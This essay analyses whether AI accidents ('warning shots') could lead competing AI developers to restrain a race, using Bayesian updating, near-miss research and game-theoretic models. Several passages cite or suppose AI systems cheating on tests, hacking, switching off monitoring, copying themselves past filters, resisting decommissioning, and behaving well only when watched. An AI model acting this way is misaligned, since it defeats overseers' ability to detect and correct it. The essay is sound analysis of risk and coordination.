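# Warning shots in AI races: when accidents change beliefs about catastrophe and bring competitors to cooperate

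## What is a warning shot, and why might it end an AI race?

A warning shot is an artificial intelligence (AI) accident that falls short of catastrophe but gives information about how likely one is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) gives three possible examples: a trading agent told to maximise returns sets off a worldwide market crash, a system that balances load on a power grid cuts electricity to hospitals, or non-state actors use open-source models to make new pathogens. Any of these would hurt people, but the companies and governments building AI would survive and could change course. A catastrophe, by contrast, harms all of the competitors and ends the race.

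The race is the competition to build ever more capable AI, and in particular artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. The competitors are firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and states, chiefly the United States and China. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI capabilities to grow more slowly so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and the heads of several rival firms soon voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts this episode and names one obstacle to slowing down, which is that each firm may reason that a rival will press ahead if it does. A warning shot, if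 alarming enough, might remove that obstacle by changing what every competitor believes at about the same time.

A forecast could in principle change competitors' beliefs about catastrophe as an accident can, but it rests on premises that a sceptical reader can reject, and two competitors may finish reading it with their beliefs unchanged. A laboratory demonstration provides firmer evidence. Researchers build a situation in which an AI system could deceive them or try to escape, and record whether it does. But the results come from a situation the researchers created, and nobody outside the laboratory suffers a loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recall that around 2010 people would argue that the world would surely take notice if anyone caught an AI lying to its creators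 or trying to break out. Laboratories have since recorded both, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response as "a collective shrug". They think this was partly because the behaviour was rare, the scenarios were contrived, and the AI might have been playing a role.

Other authors define the term differently. *Warning shot*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, limits it to global catastrophes that lower existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) by raising concern about later catastrophes. It uses "warning sign" for any event that raises concern, even the publication of a persuasive book. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, instead requires that the event change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had been sceptical of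 existential risk from AI. One respondent objected that COVID-19 would probably fail this test as a warning about pandemics, and that perhaps no event would pass it for any existential risk.

Defining warning shots by their effect also makes it impossible to test whether they change behaviour, since only events that changed minds would count. It also lets sceptics put off worrying indefinitely. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes this pattern in arguments about nuclear war, where people who hear of Cold War near misses are reassured by them and promise to worry once a "real" warning shot arrives, usually without specifying what it would be. Defining warning shots by the information they provide avoids both problems, because we can ask how much more likely an accident was if the technology is dangerous than if it is benign, without waiting to see how people react. Under this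 definition, an accident can be informative even if everyone ignores it, or frightening but nearly uninformative, as a self-driving car crash would be for someone worried about AI systems seizing power.

### Where the term comes from

Tan cites the essay *What failure looks like*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), for the idea. People may have used the phrase in conversation earlier, since a contributor to the EA Forum entry recalled talks with the engineer Eric Drexler in which it perhaps came up.

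Christiano describes a world that has handed much of its work to AI systems, some of which seek influence. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company steals money and disappears, or a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources to avoid being decommissioned. People understand the general problem, but they find it hard to judge how large the risk to the whole system is, and mitigation may be expensive. They may therefore fail to respond until they have "a clear warning shot". Christiano adds that a society that is good at stopping small failures early may never see a medium-sized one, so good safety practice can prevent people from getting the evidence that would justify more of it.

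Christiano says only that competitors may not act without a warning shot, not that they will cooperate after one. Tan disputes the stronger claim but presents it as a common prediction, citing Christiano. On this view, a limited disaster will be a "Chernobyl moment" for AGI, set off global cooperation and put safety ahead of speed. That prediction needs much more support than Christiano's passage provides.

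### The race as a game

We can see what an accident would have to change by considering a race between two developers. Each chooses between racing, which means developing at full speed, and restraint, which means slowing down to lower the shared risk. We first assume that no catastrophe is possible. If both show restraint, each earns 6; if both race, each earns 4. If only one races, it earns 10 and the other earns 2. These numbers are invented, in arbitrary units, to make the reasoning easy to check.

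A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Joint restraint is not an equilibrium here, because either developer can raise its payoff from 6 to 10 by racing. Joint racing is an equilibrium, because a developer that slowed down alone would drop from 4 to 2. Each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, yet both would prefer 6 each to 4 each. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, as Abraham and colleagues recount, and the name refers to two suspects interrogated separately, each of whom does better by betraying the other.

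In a coordination game, joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria, because each developer does best by matching what it expects its rival to do. A developer is no longer tempted to cheat on a rival that holds back, but it still has difficulty knowing what its rival will do.

Shared risk can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. The simplest picture of an arms race leaves out the risk of accidents. In the nuclear example in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a country loses 1 by building weapons and takes 2 from its opponent if it gets them first; if both build, each loses 1 and neither takes anything. The AI models add a loss from accidents that falls on both competitors. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends the profits of both firms, and in Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries are harmed if either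 one develops a risky AGI. A competitor therefore cannot make itself safe just by holding back. Abraham and colleagues find that the race is a prisoner's dilemma as long as the expected gain from racing alone exceeds the shared loss, and a coordination game when the loss is larger.

The two-developer example can take in shared risk as follows. The world is in one of two states, and the developers do not know which. In the benign state no catastrophe can occur. In the dangerous state the chance of catastrophe is 0.3 if one developer races and 0.4 if both do; if neither races it is zero. A catastrophe costs each developer 40, including one that held back. Let *p* be the probability that the developers give to the dangerous state. If both race, each earns 4 and faces, in the dangerous state, an expected loss of 0.4 × 40 = 16, so the expected payoff is 4 − 16*p*. If only one races, the expected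 loss in the dangerous state is 0.3 × 40 = 12, and both developers bear it. The full set of expected payoffs, with the first developer's listed first, is:

| | Second developer: restraint | Second developer: racing |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer: restraint** | 6, 6 | 2 − 12*p*, 10 − 12*p* |
| **First developer: racing** | 10 − 12*p*, 2 − 12*p* | 4 − 16*p*, 4 − 16*p* |

The quantity *p* is a belief, so evidence can change it. The prior is the value of *p* before the developers see the evidence, and the posterior is the value afterwards. The hope is that an accident raises *p* from a prior at which the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma to a posterior at which they form a coordination game.

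### Why one round of play is too few

The table describes a game in which both developers choose once, at the same moment, so no new evidence can arrive before they decide. One can compare the results for a low *p* and a high *p*, but these are two separate games, and neither includes the event that would change *p* from one value to the other. The table also cannot show whether developers who expect to learn more next year would race in the meantime or wait.

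In several formal models of AI races, the players decide only once. Fudenberg and Koh describe the models of Armstrong and colleagues (2016) and de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) as static games of this kind between firms. In the basic model of Abraham and colleagues, players also make a single simultaneous choice, although they acknowledge that countries and firms regularly revise their strategies as they learn more.

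A warning shot can affect a race only if the players are ignorant of some fact about the danger, the chance of a survivable accident depends on that fact, and the players still have a decision to make. A model with repeated decisions may not meet all these conditions. Abraham and colleagues analyse a second version in which two countries choose afresh in every round until one of them reaches AGI, but both know from the outset how bad a risky AGI would be, so they have nothing to learn about it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any time, but the only possible accident is the disaster that ends the game. Fudenberg and Koh cite work by Stafford and colleagues (2022) that comes closer to meeting these conditions, on a race to implement a risky technology in which players can learn more by waiting.

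### From an accident to joint restraint

Once there is time for it, the hope becomes a sequence of five steps:

1. An accident happens.
2. The competitors learn of it.
3. They raise their estimates of the risk of catastrophe.
4. The higher estimate changes each competitor's best strategy.
5. The competitors move to restraint together.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so small doubts about each one compound. If every step had an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence would happen about one time in three.

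The accident may never happen. Kokotajlo argued that the range between an AI too weak to do frightening damage and one too capable to fail at a takeover is narrow, and that a system within it would probably recognise its position and wait. He gave roughly a 5 per cent chance to a scenario in which such a system attempts a takeover and fails partway. The respondent who had objected to his definition expected many accidents, such as AI employees embezzling funds, AI assistants threatening their users and AI soldiers deserting. The two disagree about how similar dangerous systems would be. Kokotajlo's argument is strongest if all of them want to take over the world and can wait, which the respondent considered perhaps 10 to 20 per cent likely.

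An accident that does happen may stay hidden. The same respondent thought that failing systems would try to cover up their failures, and developers may also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Fudenberg and Koh point to the gap between the systems firms have released and the more capable ones they run internally. Rivals and governments may not see an accident with an internal system.

Learning of the accident may not raise anyone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that a superintelligent AI would not make a survivable mistake. Any warning would therefore have to come from a much weaker system, and observers could reasonably doubt that it showed what a stronger system would do. They imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might conclude that the danger was always AI in the wrong hands,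 and that they must hurry to build a better system to defend against pandemics.

Tan's objection concerns the fourth step. Tan accepts that an accident may raise developers' estimates of the damage a catastrophe would do, but denies that this would slow them down. In Tan's model, a developer compares deploying AGI first with coming second. It suffers the same loss from a misaligned AGI either way, so the loss cancels out of the comparison, however large it is. A developer that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's would even speed up. This result depends heavily on the assumption that somebody deploys AGI in both cases. In the two-developer example, a developer whose rival holds back chooses between some risk and none, so the loss does not cancel.

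Tan allows that an accident could work if it were severe enough to make governments impose liability for unsafe deployment or a rule for sharing the winner's gains. Abraham and colleagues mention a related possibility, which their model omits, that minor accidents provoke a public backlash that shrinks the advantage of being first. In both cases the accident changes the payoffs directly, so it could slow developers even if their beliefs about catastrophe did not change.

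The last step can fail even when every competitor is convinced of the danger. Joint racing is still an equilibrium of a coordination game, and in all the games that Abraham and colleagues analyse, a country that believes its rival will accelerate wants to accelerate too. They conclude that cooperation needs common knowledge of the risks and some way to verify what the other side is doing. The EA Forum entry calls a warning that supplies this common knowledge a "fire alarm". If two developers each learned of an accident privately, both could come to fear a catastrophe and still keep racing, because neither would know that the other had heard.

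## How much should one accident change a belief about catastrophe?

A competitor that learns of an accident has to decide how far to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to apply in terms of odds. The odds of the dangerous state are its probability divided by the probability of the benign state, so a 10% chance of danger means odds of 1 to 9. If *A* is the accident and the vertical bar means "given", the rule is:

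P(dangerous | *A*) / P(benign | *A*) = (P(dangerous) / P(benign)) × (P(*A* | dangerous) / P(*A* | benign))

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the accident is if the technology is dangerous than if it is benign. This is because the posterior probability of each state is its prior probability times the chance of the accident in that state, divided by the overall chance of the accident. The overall chance is the same for both states, so it cancels when we divide one posterior by the other.

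How much the odds of danger should change depends only on the ratio of the accident's probabilities in the two states. Someone who thinks the accident had a 20% chance of happening in the dangerous state and a 4% chance in the benign one should multiply the odds of danger by 5, and so should someone who thinks the chances were 0.2% and 0.04%. The death toll and the press coverage matter only if they would be more likely in one state than in the other. The table gives the posterior probability of danger for three priors and three likelihood ratios.

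| Prior | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.0% | 9.3% | 29.0% |
| 10% | 14.3% | 35.7% | 69.0% |
| 25% | 33.3% | 62.5% | 87.0% |

An accident with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 barely changes anyone's belief. A ratio of 20 moves a person who began at 10% to above two-thirds, but a person who began at 2% should still think the technology is probably benign. That sceptic would need a ratio of 49 to reach even odds, while someone who began at 25% would need only 3. Two competitors can therefore agree on the ratio and still hold very different beliefs, and in practice they may disagree on the ratio too.

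These ratios have to come from arguments about how the technology works and why it failed, because nobody can measure them directly. An insurer can count how often cars with bad brakes crash and how often other cars do, but nobody can count AI accidents across many worlds where AI is dangerous and many where it is benign.

### What makes a small failure informative

A small failure is informative about a large one mainly when the same thing would cause both. Frosch's *Notes toward a Theory of Accident Precursors and Catastrophic System Failure* begins with the old rhyme in which a missing nail leads to the loss of a horseshoe, then the horse, the rider and the battle. Each loss causes the next, so preventing any earlier loss would save the battle. But if the blacksmith has been using bad nails, the horses share a cause of failure, and one lost shoe is a reason to worry about every horse in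 the army.

The failure must also be rare in the benign state. Its probability in the dangerous state cannot exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by its probability in the benign state. The relevant probability is that the failure happens at least once across all users, so heavy use lowers this limit. Suppose a benign system would do some alarming thing once in a million sessions on average. Over a million sessions, the chance that it happens at least once is about 63%, so learning that it has happened cannot carry a likelihood ratio above 1.6, however sinister the transcript.

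Observers also need to know what caused the accident. Suppose the chance that an AI system switches off its monitoring to avoid oversight in a given year is 10% in the dangerous state and 0.5% in the benign one, a ratio of 20. Suppose also that careless engineers switch it off by mistake in 4.5% of years in either state. Outsiders who cannot tell the two causes apart will see the monitoring fail in about 14.5% of years in the dangerous state and 5% in the benign one, a ratio of only 2.9. An investigation that reliably rules out carelessness would bring the ratio back to 20.

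Such an investigation may never settle the matter. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect experts to disagree about what any single observation means, because developers have an incentive to play down worrying evidence, even to themselves.

### Weak systems and strong ones

The accident involves today's system, but competitors fear a later, more capable one. How much the accident reveals about the later system depends on how similar the two are. Suppose a developer gives both today's and later systems a 10% chance of having a dangerous flaw, and an accident with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises its estimate for today's systems to 69%. If later systems are certain to match today's in having or lacking the flaw, 69% is also the right estimate for them. If there is only an even chance that they match, and otherwise today's systems reveal nothing about later ones,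 the right estimate is halfway between 69% and 10%, or about 40%. If the chance is one in ten, the accident raises the estimate for later systems only from 10% to about 16%.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that any survivable accident would have to come from a much weaker system, the similarity between the accident and a catastrophe is low. They also don't expect harm to grow smoothly with ability. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so there may be no unambiguously alarming behaviour while systems are still too weak to be a serious threat. In their example of the terrorist with a biological weapon, a company could also reply that the AI was too stupid to notice that someone had tricked it past its safeguards, and that the remedy is a more intelligent AI.

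The objection works well for failures of competence. A system that cuts power to a hospital because it misjudged demand will probably misjudge demand less often as it improves, and its mistakes are little evidence about a system that could outwit its overseers. The objection works less well for failures of intent, where a system pursues an aim its developers did not want, or failures of scope, where it acts outside the task or permissions it was given. Greater ability does not by itself correct either kind of failure, and it gives the system more means to pursue the unwanted aim or exceed its permissions.

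Two incidents that Yudkowsky and Soares list as existing warning signs fit this reply. Anthropic's Claude models cheated on coding problems, and OpenAI's o1 model resorted to hacking to win a security challenge. Both may have happened because training rewards models for reaching a measured result, even when they don't reach it the way the developers intended. A later model trained the same way will have the same incentive and more skill in acting on it. The small failure and the feared one would then have a common cause, despite the difference in ability.

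Even so, a catastrophe requires both a model with dangerous aims and a failure to stop it, and the reply covers only the aims. Cheating by a weak model is evidence about the aims that a training method produces, but much poorer evidence about whether people could stop a strong model with those aims, because they caught the weak one. A strong model might also recognise when people are watching and behave well, in which case a long period without accidents would be weak evidence of safety.

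### Several accidents with one cause

Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's database, and observers give the accident a ratio of 5. A week later, another copy of the same model does the same at another company. Because the two copies have the same flaws, the first accident makes the second more likely within each state of the world. Observers therefore can't simply multiply 5 by 5, which would give a combined ratio of 25 and raise a prior of 10% to 74%.

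Observers who know of the first accident should count the second only for the evidence it adds. If a second deletion had a 90% chance of following in the dangerous state and a 75% chance in the benign one, its ratio is 0.9/0.75, or 1.2. The combined ratio is then 6, and the posterior is 40%, compared with 36% after the first accident alone. A third and a fourth deletion would add less still. People would learn from them how widely companies had deployed the flawed model, but hardly anything more about the risk of catastrophe.

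When small failures share a cause with a potential catastrophe, the first one is informative about the catastrophe, but the next adds little new evidence. Accidents at separate firms, with different models and training data, are closer to independent evidence, although firms copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff. If the same failure appears at several firms, it is also harder to blame on one firm's carelessness.

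### The damage that did not happen

Many accidents that might serve as warning shots would be near misses. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines a near miss as an event that had a nontrivial chance of ending in disaster but, by luck, did not. Such an event suggests danger because something went wrong, but it may also suggest safety because the harm stayed small.

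Bayes' rule can account for both the dangerous attempt and the safeguard's success. Suppose an AI agent tries to copy itself to an outside server and a network filter stops it. The attempt is 5 times as probable in the dangerous state as in the benign one. The filter would stop such an attempt 90% of the time in the benign state but only 30% of the time in the dangerous one, where systems are better at getting around safeguards. The filter's success then has a likelihood ratio of 1/3, and the whole episode has a ratio of 5 × 1/3, or about 1.7, which raises a prior of 10% to 16%. If the attempt had a ratio of only 2, the prior would fall to 7%, so a developer can be right to feel reassured by a near miss.

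Containment is reassuring only if the safeguard caused it. If an engineer happened to check the right log in time, and was equally likely to do so in either state, the containment has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence either way. The full ratio of 5 then applies, and the posterior is 36%. Investigating why the damage stayed small is therefore as useful as investigating why the failure occurred. Tinsley and colleagues exclude last-minute heroic efforts from their definition for a related reason, since they want to study good outcomes that depended on chance.

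### Learning a repair

Engineers can also learn from an accident how to prevent the next one. They may then lower their estimate of future risk, even as they raise their estimate of the risk they had been running.

In the race between two developers described earlier, the chance of catastrophe is 0.4 in the dangerous state if both race. With a prior of 10% on the dangerous state, the overall chance is 4%. After an accident with a ratio of 20, it rises to 28%, which is also the developers' new estimate of the risk they were already taking. Suppose the accident also exposes the flaw, and they attempt a repair that would make the technology benign if it worked. If they are 90% sure that it worked, the remaining risk is 2.8%, below the original 4%. If they are 50% sure, the risk is 14%. The accident should leave them less worried than they were at the start only if they are more than about 86%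 sure that the repair worked.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case in which engineers did learn from an accident how to fix the problem. In January 1967, a fire during a launch simulation killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA found that the probable cause was damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and that the pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin had made the fire worse. The spacecraft NASA built afterwards worked on fifteen of the next sixteen missions. Aviation investigators study each crash in similar detail, and fatal accidents in the United States now happen less than once in twenty million flight hours.

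They argue that AI companies cannot do this, because nobody understands the inside of an AI system the way engineers understand a rocket. A company whose model misbehaves retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. They say it was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases that ended in psychosis and suicide.

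If they are right, retraining can reduce the number of visible accidents without removing their cause. A developer that saw fewer failures might easily become 90% sure that a repair had worked when it should be much less sure. Its estimate of the risk would then fall to about what it was before the accident, and it would have about as much reason to slow down as it did then.

### How people respond to near misses

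These calculations describe how a careful reasoner would respond. Experiments on near misses suggest that people often respond to the outcome instead.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Both groups rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, but significantly differently after a failure. Since the people from NASA did this too, inexperience alone probably doesn't explain it.

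A second set of studies looked at people's decisions. In one experiment by Dillon and Tinsley, all the students saw data on failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. The students entered operations day by day, with payoffs at stake, and could consult estimates of wheel damage. Those who had the near-miss information chose the riskier option more often than those who didn't.

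Dillon and Tinsley concluded that Bayesian learning did not explain this, though in principle it could, since a near miss can be evidence that a safeguard works. Participants felt less at risk, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that the feeling comes from mental associations and the estimate from applying rules, so one can change without the other. At an AI developer, the risk team could raise its estimate after an accident while the executives who decide how fast to go feel safer than before.

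Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, attributes the riskier choices to base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how often something happens in general and too much to the particular case. If so, the remedy would be to remind people how often failures happen overall. That is easier for hurricanes than for AI, where nobody knows the overall frequency.

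Tinsley and colleagues found that near misses can make people bolder or more cautious, depending on how they interpret the event. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger of the next hazard and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. The pattern held for household evacuation before a hurricane, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different amounts of real experience of such hazards.

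Dillon's *Close encounters* calls the first kind of event a resilient near miss and the second a vulnerable one. Visible harm seems to make the difference. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told some participants about an earlier hurricane near miss with no bad consequences, others about one with conspicuous bad consequences, and a third group nothing. The people who heard about the harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than either other group. They were also more optimistic in general, which accounted for at least part of the effect, but their willingness to take risks was no different.

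Evidence from outside the laboratory is less consistent. *Close encounters* describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of people in South Carolina who evacuated ahead of Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which struck North Carolina instead. The unnecessary evacuation affected their decisions only slightly when Hurricane Fran came later. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* reviews research on farm accidents, which found that near misses sometimes made farmers more careful and sometimes made them more confident of their own control. There is also some evidence that the added caution fades with time.

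How an organisation treats safety may affect whether its staff notice near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that Peter Madsen's research on NASA found people recognised more near misses when leaders stressed the importance of the project and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency. A developer in a race has reason to put efficiency ahead of safety, and so might overlook the near misses that would justify slowing down.

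None of these experiments set rivals against each other. Dillon says researchers still need to find out what happens when members of a group share their experiences after some have had a resilient near miss and others a vulnerable one. Competing AI developers could easily be in that position. A firm whose safeguards stopped an accident may take this as proof that they work, while rivals reading the same report may see how close the accident came to happening.

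## At what level of perceived risk does restraint become possible?

In the earlier example, an accident changes what the two developers should do only if it moves *p*, the probability they give to the dangerous state, past a threshold that depends on what the rival does. If the rival holds back, restraint earns 6 and racing earns 10 − 12*p*, so restraint is better once *p* exceeds 1/3. If the rival races, restraint earns 2 − 12*p* and racing earns 4 − 16*p*, so restraint is better only once *p* exceeds 1/2.

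The threshold beliefs are 1/3 and 1/2. Below 1/3, joint racing is the only equilibrium. From 1/3 to 1/2, joint racing and joint restraint are both equilibria. Above 1/2, joint restraint is the only equilibrium, because each developer does better by holding back whatever its rival does.

To raise perceived risk to a given threshold, an accident would need a likelihood ratio equal to the odds at that threshold (1 to 2 or 1 to 1) divided by the prior odds.

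| Prior | Ratio that makes restraint possible | Ratio that rules out racing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 24.5 | 49 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 9 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 3 |

The monitoring failure described earlier shows how much an investigation can matter. Before anyone knew its cause, the failure had a ratio of 2.9, which would leave racing as the only equilibrium for developers who initially put the risk at 10%. Once investigators had ruled out carelessness, the ratio was 20, enough to take the same developers past both thresholds. A ratio of 20 is still too low for developers who initially put the risk at 2%.

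The table assumes that both developers have the same prior. If one began at 10% and the other at 2%, an accident with a ratio of 8 would raise their estimates to 47% and 14%. The sceptic would race, and the worried developer would do best to race too, because its estimate would still be below 1/2. Joint restraint is possible only once the more sceptical developer's estimate passes 1/3.

### What moves the thresholds

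Each threshold equals the gain from racing divided by the expected loss that racing adds in the dangerous state. Against a rival that holds back, racing gains 4 and adds an expected loss of 0.3 × 40 = 12, so the threshold is 4/12. Against a rival that races, racing gains 2 and adds an expected loss of 0.1 × 40 = 4, so the threshold is 2/4.

If the developers believed that a catastrophe would cost 80 instead of 40, both thresholds would halve, to 1/6 and 1/4. An accident can therefore make restraint possible by raising either the estimated probability of a catastrophe or its estimated cost. But an alarming accident may also show how capable the technology is, and so raise the estimated prize. If the payoff from racing alone were 14 instead of 10, a developer would need to give the dangerous state a probability of 2/3 before it would match a rival's restraint. Between 1/2 and 2/3, one developer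 would race and the other would hold back, as in the game of chicken.

The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives the threshold as the overall probability that building superintelligence ends in doom. If the outcome where nobody builds is valued at zero, a lone builder expects no net gain when the probability of winning times the value of winning equals the probability of doom times its harm. Joint restraint therefore becomes an equilibrium at a 10% probability of doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more.

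Whether those probabilities are high enough depends on how much each person values winning. One commenter pointed out that building superintelligence quickly might let someone who would otherwise die of old age live almost forever. A decision-maker who thinks this way might accept a much higher risk than the post's ratios allow.

### A race against safety research

In the model of Fudenberg and Koh, each of two firms develops at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the capability frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or how prepared institutions are, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. The firms cannot make it rise faster, and a firm that keeps racing will eventually overtake it.

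Disaster cannot happen while the frontier is at or below the safety threshold. Above the threshold, the hazard rate is either constant or rises with the distance between the two. The hazard depends on the frontier's position, not its speed, so firms that pause remain at risk until the safety threshold catches up with the frontier.

Until a disaster ends both firms' profits, each firm earns exp(αx − βy), where x is its own capability and y is its rival's. A firm's profit therefore rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits rise when they advance equally.

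Fudenberg and Koh compare two pairs of strategies. In the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing profile, tied firms race up to the safety threshold, then advance only as fast as the threshold does. If they are slightly past the threshold, they pause until it catches up, but if they are far past it, they keep racing because the wait would not be worthwhile. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up. The leader chooses how far to race before pausing for its rival or for safety, and never pauses if it is far enough above the threshold.

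The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the safety threshold worth what it is worth under the actual hazard. In equilibria where firms respond only to the current capabilities and safety threshold, there are three regions:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not.
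- If it is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, the racing and pacing profiles are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, the pacing profile is an equilibrium and the racing profile is not.

The lower cutoff comes from comparing the outcome when both firms race with the outcome when both pace. Racing increases each firm's speed by 1 − *g*, which adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to the growth rate of each firm's profit. If the hazard is smaller than this, both firms do better when both race, and either can secure at least the racing payoff by racing. The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival races regardless. Slowing down reduces that firm's profit growth by (1 − *g*)α, a larger amount, because the rival does not slow down too. The hazard must therefore be higher before a firm benefits from slowing down alone.

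In one numerical example, α is 2, β is 1, *g* is 1/2 and the discount rate is 3, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them. From a tie at the safety threshold, pacing together is worth 0.40 per unit of initial profit, and racing together is worth about 0.34. But a leader that paces while its rival catches up, and then has to resume racing, earns 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing throughout. Both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

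Fudenberg and Koh prove that a higher hazard never shrinks the range of conditions under which the pacing profile is an equilibrium, and never widens the range for the racing profile. Faster safety progress and greater patience have the same effect. These results compare separate games, in each of which both firms know the hazard from the start. The theorems do not directly cover a warning shot that raises the perceived hazard, say from 0.4 to 0.9. Applying the model to that case assumes that before the accident the firms did not expect to learn anything about the hazard, and that after it they do not expect to learn more.

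An accident could also persuade firms that safety research is further behind than they had thought, which could make restraint harder. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, tied firms would pause only if they were no more than about 0.06 above the safety threshold, a gap that safety research closes in about an eighth of a unit of time. If they learned that they were further above the threshold, they would keep racing.

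### Hidden capabilities

Fudenberg and Koh represent the gap between firms' internal and released systems as a fixed lag before a new model becomes public and begins to generate profit and risk. A firm that breaks away from joint pacing can race unobserved during the lag. By the time its rival sees this and starts racing too, the firm has a lasting lead.

Joint pacing fails at every lag if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it can survive any lag if the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff. If the effective hazard is between the cutoffs and the hazard itself never reaches the upper one, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough. With the same numbers, the longest lag that allows pacing is about 0.09 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.6 and about 0.61 at a constant hazard of 0.9. An accident that raised the perceived hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 would therefore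 let firms tolerate about seven times as much delay in seeing what their rivals were doing.

### A catastrophe that cancels out

Tan's objection to warning shots rests on the payoffs of two players competing to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AGI is aligned, meaning that it stays compatible with human welfare, and is worth *V*. The follower gets a share *S* of that value, which is close to zero if the winner takes nearly everything. With probability 1 − π the AGI is misaligned, and each player loses *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

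Leader: (1 − *S*) × π × *V* − (1 − π) × *D* − *I*

Follower: *S* × π × *V* − (1 − π) × *D*

The catastrophe term, (1 − π) × *D*, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out of the difference between them. A player therefore prefers to lead whenever *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π), which Tan calls the preemption threshold. The threshold does not contain *D*, so expecting a larger catastrophe does not make a player deploy later.

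Deployment is profitable in itself only if the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires *V* to exceed (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π). This survival threshold rises with *D*. Tan calls the range of values between the preemption and survival thresholds the "suicide region". A player there deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose even more by coming second.

Suppose that *S* is 0, *I* is 10, π is 0.8 and *D* is 200. The preemption threshold is then 12.5 and the survival threshold is 62.5. If AGI is worth 30, the leader expects to lose 26 and the follower 40. If an accident then convinces both players that the damage from a catastrophe, *D*, would be 400, the leader expects to lose 66 and the follower 80, so leading is still better by 14. The survival threshold rises to 112.5, which widens the region of loss-making deployment.

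This argument applies to the cost of a catastrophe, not its probability. Tan treats a warning shot as evidence that *D* is larger, but an accident may instead be evidence that π is smaller, and the preemption threshold still depends on π. If π falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the threshold rises from 12.5 to 20. When AGI is worth 30, the same fall shrinks the advantage of leading from 14 to 5, and the player waits if π falls below 1/3.

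The player waits because an AGI that probably won't work as intended may not repay the cost of deploying it. Fear of catastrophe doesn't affect the choice, since the catastrophe term still cancels. If AGI were worth 1,000 instead of 30, π would have to fall below 1% before the player waited. A warning shot that changes beliefs about probability can therefore slow players in Tan's model, but only slightly if the prize is large compared with the cost of deployment.

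### Why a worried developer might speed up

If a player thinks its own AGI is more likely to be aligned than its rival's, the catastrophe terms no longer cancel, and leading lowers the risk the player believes it faces. Tan calls this extra benefit the "saviour premium". It equals *D* × (π_self − π_rival), the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of alignment.

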